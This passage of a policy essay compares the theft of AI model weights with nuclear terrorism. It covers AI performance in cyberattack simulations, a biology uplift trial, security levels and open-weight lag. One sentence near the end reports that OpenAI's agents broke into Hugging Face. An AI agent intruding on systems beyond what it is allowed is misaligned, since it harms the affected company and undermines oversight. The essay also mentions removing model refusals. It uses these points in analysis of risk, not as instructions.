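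Even with these models, according to AISI, a real attacker would still have to get into the network and avoid or outpace its defenders. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error started the models further inside the network than AISI had intended, though without login credentials. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well they could break in from outside. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations not to treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

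Separate tests suggest that AI models are improving more slowly at avoiding detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100 percent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52 percent on evasion, compared with 51 percent for the older model. Irregular concluded that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

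The remaining work in a network attack is therefore closer to delivery than to weaponization. Criminals have been breaking into companies, hiding from security teams and collecting ransoms for years without these models. A gang that already does this could use a stolen model for the work that used to require its most skilled people.

### Work in a laboratory

Making a biological weapon requires someone to handle living material, which a model can explain but can't do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of how much such explanations help, run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 had access to leading models and the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet.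 The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, which makes the trial relevant to stolen weights.

Participants worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Four people with access to the models (5.2 percent) and five with only the internet (6.6 percent) completed all the core tasks. A difference of one person is no evidence that the models helped or hurt.

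The groups differed more on the separate tasks. In growing cells, 69 percent of the group with the models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner, though the gap in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. The models were less useful for assembling DNA because they often suggested incorrect sequences and supplies. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching than by reading.

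Hong and colleagues also pooled the results after the trial and estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect, although they put the probability of some benefit at about 85 percent. For the core sequence alone, the estimate was 1.3, with an upper limit of about 2.4. With only the internet, 6.6 percent of people finished the sequence. These estimates imply that 9 percent would finish with the models, or 16 percent at the upper limit, so most novices would still fail.

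Low completion rates limit what the trial can show. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the other group to finish. They calculated that, with so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The laboratory conditions also differed from those a terrorist group would face. Hong and colleagues supplied the building, equipment and materials, and divided the work into separate tasks. A terrorist group would have to arrange all of this itself and stay hidden. But it might have trained members, more than eight weeks and a newer model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

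Developers have been more worried about their own models. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced actors, but did not think it had crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

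The trial and Anthropic's judgment are compatible because they concern different people. A novice who can't keep cells alive gains little from expert advice, but a trained team with a working laboratory may lack only the specialized knowledge that a model has.

A capable model might have helped Aum Shinrikyo's failed biological program by making up for some of the program head's inexperience with bacteria. It could not have supplied the harmful strains the sect probably never had, or made its scientists willing to tell Asahara that his weapon didn't work. Someone who stole model weights to build a biological weapon would therefore still have to do something like weaponization. A model probably makes that work easier, but nobody has measured by how much for the people most likely to succeed.

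### Who would want the model

Few terrorist groups ever tried to get a nuclear bomb, largely because it was of little use to most of them, but a capable model is useful to almost any criminal. Bengio and colleagues list scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent as documented misuses of AI, though they say systematic data on how common these are remain limited. Such crimes require little work after the model has produced its output. In an email scam, for example, most of the work is writing a convincing message.

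Governments also belong on the list, because of espionage and sabotage. Bengio and colleagues also note that, according to AI companies' security analyses, criminals and groups linked to states are using AI tools in cyber operations. AI-assisted attacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack took down some of the online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. Attackers can use models that are on sale or free to download instead of stealing weights, but these attacks show that the desire to misuse AI is already widespread.

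Some criminals want models without safeguards. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (Metta, Chang et al., 2024) describes WormGPT, a chatbot based on a 2021 open-weight model and advertised as a tool for writing malicious software. It was far weaker than current models, but it appealed to criminals because it did not refuse their requests.

The restraints that kept most groups away from nuclear weapons are much weaker for the theft of model weights. Unlike a separatist movement, a fraud ring has no popular support to lose, and a criminal who uses a model to write better scam emails is still using a familiar method. Governments constantly spy on one another without starting wars. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) accordingly imagined a foreign actor stealing a powerful model's weights.

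When each attempt is unlikely to work, the overall risk depends heavily on how many people try. In Bunn's optimistic case, a nuclear plot has a 0.8 percent chance of success, so one attempt in ten years keeps the risk for that decade below 1 percent, while a hundred attempts would raise it to about 55 percent. Low odds of success have protected cities partly because so few groups have tried, and the same odds would protect much less against a crime that thousands of people want to commit.

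The comparison is weaker because wanting what a model can do is different from wanting to steal its weights, which is a difficult crime. Most swindlers can manage with a model they can buy or download, so theft is worth the trouble only if the stolen model is much better. That advantage may also not last long. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that British officials think abilities comparable to those in the Zero Energy test may appear in open-weight models in 2027. The likely thieves are therefore fewer, such as intelligence services and the most ambitious criminals, but they probably still far outnumber the groups that have tried to get a bomb.

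The other difference is that the crimes many people want to commit usually do less damage each time than a nuclear explosion would. Among the misuses of a model, a biological attack comes closest to a nuclear attack in potential death toll, and groups that want biological weapons are probably about as rare as groups that want a nuclear bomb. Aum wanted both. The shortage of willing groups and the difficulty of the work may both still give some protection against a biological attack, although a stolen model would make the work easier.

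The table sets the steps of a nuclear plot beside those for stolen weights, with separate columns for network attacks and biological weapons.

| Step | Nuclear bomb | Stolen weights used for a network attack | Stolen weights used for a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting it | Aum, al-Qaeda and some North Caucasus militants | Many criminals and some governments, though fewer would steal weights | Few groups, including Aum |
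| Acquiring it | Tens of kilograms of guarded uranium, or less plutonium | A copy of a file | A copy of a file |
| Making it usable | Specialists and a hidden workshop; estimated chance of success from 0.4% to 40% | Chips, software and removal of refusals | The same, plus a laboratory, biological materials and practical skill |
| Carrying out the attack | Move the device to the target and set it off | Get into the network and avoid its defenders | Spread the agent so that it infects people |
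| Trying again after a failure | Perhaps impossible, if the group has material for only one device | Cheap, unless the first attempt alerted the defenders | Possible but slow; Aum tried in 1990 and again in 1993 |

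## Whether guarding can work for something that can be copied

A terrorist who wants a bomb has to get tens of kilograms of uranium out of a building, while a thief of model weights has to copy a file. The difference affects whether the owner notices the theft and how many people can use what the thief took.

### Copies and kilograms

A nuclear explosion uses up the bomb's material, so a group that wants more bombs has to steal more. Stolen material is also missing from the owner's stock. The owner may not notice the loss, as the owners of most seized material apparently did not, but a careful inventory can still find it years later. If the police recover the material, the danger from that theft ends.

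Copying a model's weights leaves the original files in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The only traces are in the records of who opened the weights and what left the network. The thief can hand out any number of perfect copies, and if the police seize one, the others still work. Once someone posts the weights publicly, nobody can recall them.

Bomb material also stays useful far longer than stolen weights. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and uranium-235 has a much longer one. A group could hide stolen uranium for a decade while it looked for an engineer. Stolen weights don't wear out either, but the thief's advantage shrinks as better models appear and as defenders learn what the stolen model can do.

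*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why model weights are worth stealing. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief therefore avoids almost all the expense, much as someone with stolen bomb material skips most of the work of the Manhattan Project.

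A leading model takes up terabytes, which helps the defenders. A connection that carries a gigabyte per second would move one terabyte in about 17 minutes, but if the hardware allowed only a megabyte per second, the transfer would take almost 12 days. Customers of a chatbot might not notice such a limit, because text takes up little space. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought them incredibly useful, while others thought them ineffective and impossible to impose without severe harm to legitimate use. A thief might also compress the file or send it out over several connections.

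Some thieves don't need the weights. They can question a model many times and train another on its answers, which is called distillation. They can also steal the research ideas behind the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* says these ideas are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of them. But whoever steals an idea still has to pay to train a model, so this kind of theft suits a rival company or a government better than a terrorist group.

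### Security set by class of attacker

An AI company can decide which attackers it must be able to stop, as a government does when it sets a design basis threat for its nuclear sites. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and described the security a company would need against each.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
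|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Login with more than a password, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
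| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely separate network, eight independent layers |

Each of RAND's security levels includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND lists 38 ways to attack, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real targets. A company can't make up for weak defenses against one method by strengthening its defenses against another. If its network is well secured but a less secure copy of the weights exists elsewhere, a thief can take that copy.

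Level 2 does not cover threats from the company's own employees, although they are among the biggest risks at that level. Level 3 groups them with terrorists and criminal gangs because stopping any of them takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

Anthropic and OpenAI both published policies in 2023 that tie a model's protection to its capabilities. RAND noted that companies often define the levels in such policies by the attackers they want to stop, but that none had yet set out concrete security measures. RAND offered its own levels as a rough blueprint, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now contains draft requirements for the fifth. A written policy shows which attackers a company wants to stop, but it is weak evidence of whether the company could stop them.

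The experts mostly agreed about the first two levels and disagreed more about each higher one. Some thought the third level would stop every attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some insisted that a company can't secure its weights without cutting access to perhaps a few dozen people, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. RAND concluded that the fifth level was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

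### Terrorists and insiders, but not superpowers

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, draw a similar line. They want security strong enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and employees who would release weights out of conviction, but they consider it implausible to make weights safe from a superpower.

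Their reasons are partly about staff. They write that more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Forcing these researchers out would send their skills abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to damage American competitiveness without stopping the spying. They also think publicly releasing weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than governments to make biological weapons.

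One could accept all this and still object to the sharp line between states and everyone else. A government that stole weights would have to guard its own copy, and if its security was worse than the developer's, terrorists could steal the weights from it. A state can also work through an insider. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe how officials in an adversarial country might pressure a researcher on a return visit there to reveal research ideas, so good defenses against insiders would also stop some spies.

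Other specialists are less willing to give up on stopping states. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and other fields to rank what would most improve AI security. A national strategy to deter governments from stealing or sabotaging AI came first. Gekker and two other contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and, the paper discloses, could profit from some of the recommendations. Deterrence does not depend on perfect security, but governments constantly spy on one another, which suggests that it may not work well here.

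The claim that terrorists can be stopped is also weaker than it looks. RAND points out that American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. Its experts made their estimates in 2024, before models could complete the long simulated network attacks that AISI has since reported. With such a model, a criminal gang might be able to carry out attacks that used to require more resources, and a company that had prepared for the gang's old abilities would then be underprotected.

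### The record of thefts

According to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, there were no known confirmed thefts of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, however, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's language model, which leaked online in March 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. The accounts may differ because someone who leaks weights may have had permission to use them, so a leak isn't always a theft.

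According to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report, the American start-up Fireworks AI confirmed in November 2026 that intruders had accessed some customers' data and incomplete model weights. The company had found someone misusing its internal credentials on October 6, and at first said it had detected no access to customers' models. On October 24, intruders used a breach at an outside cloud provider to get into its development machines. The report doesn't identify the models, and incomplete weights may be useless, so it's unclear whether the intruders stole a working model.

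The intruders may not have been looking for weights. 林 links the incident to a criminal trade in stolen access to language models. But the incident shows that a company's security depends on its suppliers, just as the security of a nuclear shipment depends on its carrier.

The short record of known thefts is fairly good evidence that few leading closed models have leaked publicly, because a thief who posted the weights would reveal the theft immediately. A spy agency would keep its copy secret, so the record is only weak evidence about theft by governments. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

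### How much rarer theft would have to be

In Bunn's optimistic case, the ten-year risk is 0.78 percent, and a group that has the material still has only an 8 percent chance of both making a bomb and delivering it. Much of that protection disappears when a stolen item is nearly ready to use.

Suppose everything after the theft succeeds 80 percent of the time instead. Nobody has measured this rate for real attacks, but it is within the range of the best models' results on simulated networks. The next table shows the resulting risk and how unlikely theft would have to become to bring it back to 0.78 percent.

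| Case | Attempts in ten years | Success after theft | Risk if 10% of thefts succeed | Theft success rate that keeps the risk at 0.78% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunn's optimistic case | 1 | 8% | 0.78% | 10% |
| Easier to use | 1 | 80% | 7.8% | 1% |
| Easier to use, ten times as many groups | 10 | 80% | 56% | 0.1% |

Theft would have to become ten times less likely to make up for the missing difficulty, or a hundred times less likely if ten times as many groups tried. Guards who stop nine thieves in ten are adequate in Bunn's case, but in the last row they would have to stop 999 in 1,000.

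These figures hold the chance of an attack constant and leave out the damage it does. At Bunn's $4 trillion per nuclear attack, a 0.78 percent risk means an expected loss of about $31 billion. RAND cites estimates that the NotPetya software attack cost more than $10 billion. In the last row, with theft still succeeding 10 percent of the time, the ten attempts would produce about 0.78 attacks on average. If each did $10 billion of damage, the expected loss would be about $8 billion, less than in the nuclear case. Theft therefore needs to be a hundred times rarer only if the attacks would be about as destructive as a nuclear bomb. A biological attack might be that destructive, but a thief would also be much less likely to carry one out successfully after the theft.

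The table also assumes that every group has to steal its own copy. Suppose instead that the first successful thief publishes the weights. With ten groups and a 0.1 percent theft rate, the chance of at least one attack rises only from 0.8 to 1 percent. After a theft, however, all ten groups would have the model, and about eight would succeed instead of one. The person who publishes the weights need not want an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about employees who believe that everyone should have access to the technology or that AI systems should be free. Such people add to the number of theft attempts but would not appear on any list of terrorists.

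### Models anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models legally publish weights, as a leaker would do illegally, and critics can argue that guarding closed models is pointless if an equally good one will soon be free. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

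In July 2026 AISI estimated that two Chinese models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models on cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 did as well on short tests of particular skills as closed models released four months earlier, and as well on longer simulated attacks as one released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on the short tests but did worse on the long ones.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. On cyber tasks it seems to have narrowed, since AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. On general ability, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap widened slightly after October 2025. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

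A later test suggests they hadn't yet done so. The Decoder reports that the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. Someone who stole one of those American models would therefore probably have gained more than a four-month lead.

The main reply to the critics is that even a few months help defenders. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when people with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. How much the lag helps depends on how fast defenders work. If they repaired 30 percent of the remaining weak systems each month, 24 percent would still be weak after four months, compared with 81 percent if they repaired 5 percent each month.

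Many organizations are slow to fix security flaws. RAND cites criminals who broke into computers between 2015 and 2018 using flaws identified between 2010 and 2012. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores passwords, began with a flaw that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. A four-month delay probably helps banks and software companies much more than it helps a small hospital that rarely updates its machines.

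The lag was also measured on cyber tests, and AISI says those results support no conclusions about other abilities. A lag of months may help less against a biological weapon, since developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than installing a software update.

Open release is also a choice that developers and governments can change. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in July 2026 not to prohibit open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The companies argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff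 used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified their work as an attack.

A ban on publishing models with the most dangerous abilities would preserve most of the benefits of open models. But every country with a capable developer would have to accept the ban, because a model published in one country is available everywhere. Without such a ban, guarding a closed model mainly delays access to its abilities until an open model catches up.

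### Other barriers

If using stolen weights doesn't require a step as hard as building a bomb, governments could try to make it harder to get the chips needed to run them. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a license that names the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still at their recorded locations. Chips could also measure signal delays to confirm which country they were in, and stop working without regular authorization. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

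Chips, like bomb material, are physical objects that are hard to make and possible to count. But the case for controlling them rests mostly on training, which takes enormous numbers of them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power used for a model and its test scores. A stolen model is already trained and might run on a handful of chips, which inspectors could easily miss. Chip controls would do more to limit how many copies a thief could run at once than to stop the thief from running any.

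The thief could also rent the hardware, so companies that rent it out would have to check their customers. But those checks can miss intruders like the ones at Fireworks AI, who ran their own work on someone else's machines. 林 cites Google research that put the cost of such fraudulent use at up to $100,000 a day.

Controls on biological materials are a better substitute, though only for biological weapons. Some companies that make DNA to order screen their customers and refuse orders for known pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues mention this as a precedent for AI safeguards, but it would also work against someone with a stolen model, who still needs the physical material. Screening against a list may miss an unfamiliar pathogen, and a group might get a natural strain elsewhere. Aum probably failed to get a harmful strain, which suggests that lack of access to materials can still stop a well-funded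 group. Network attacks need no scarce ingredient, so the extra difficulty there has to come from the targets' own defenses.

Developers could also make the stolen file useless by itself. With confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted except inside protected hardware, so a thief would need the key as well as the file. This is the closest replacement for the difficulty of building a bomb, because it puts a hard technical step between theft and use. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that it was important, although it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024. Gekker and colleagues still listed it in 2026 as a measure to implement, and also called for a tamper-resistant hardware module to hold weights. An insider who could get the key might defeat it, and it can't protect weights that a developer chooses to publish.
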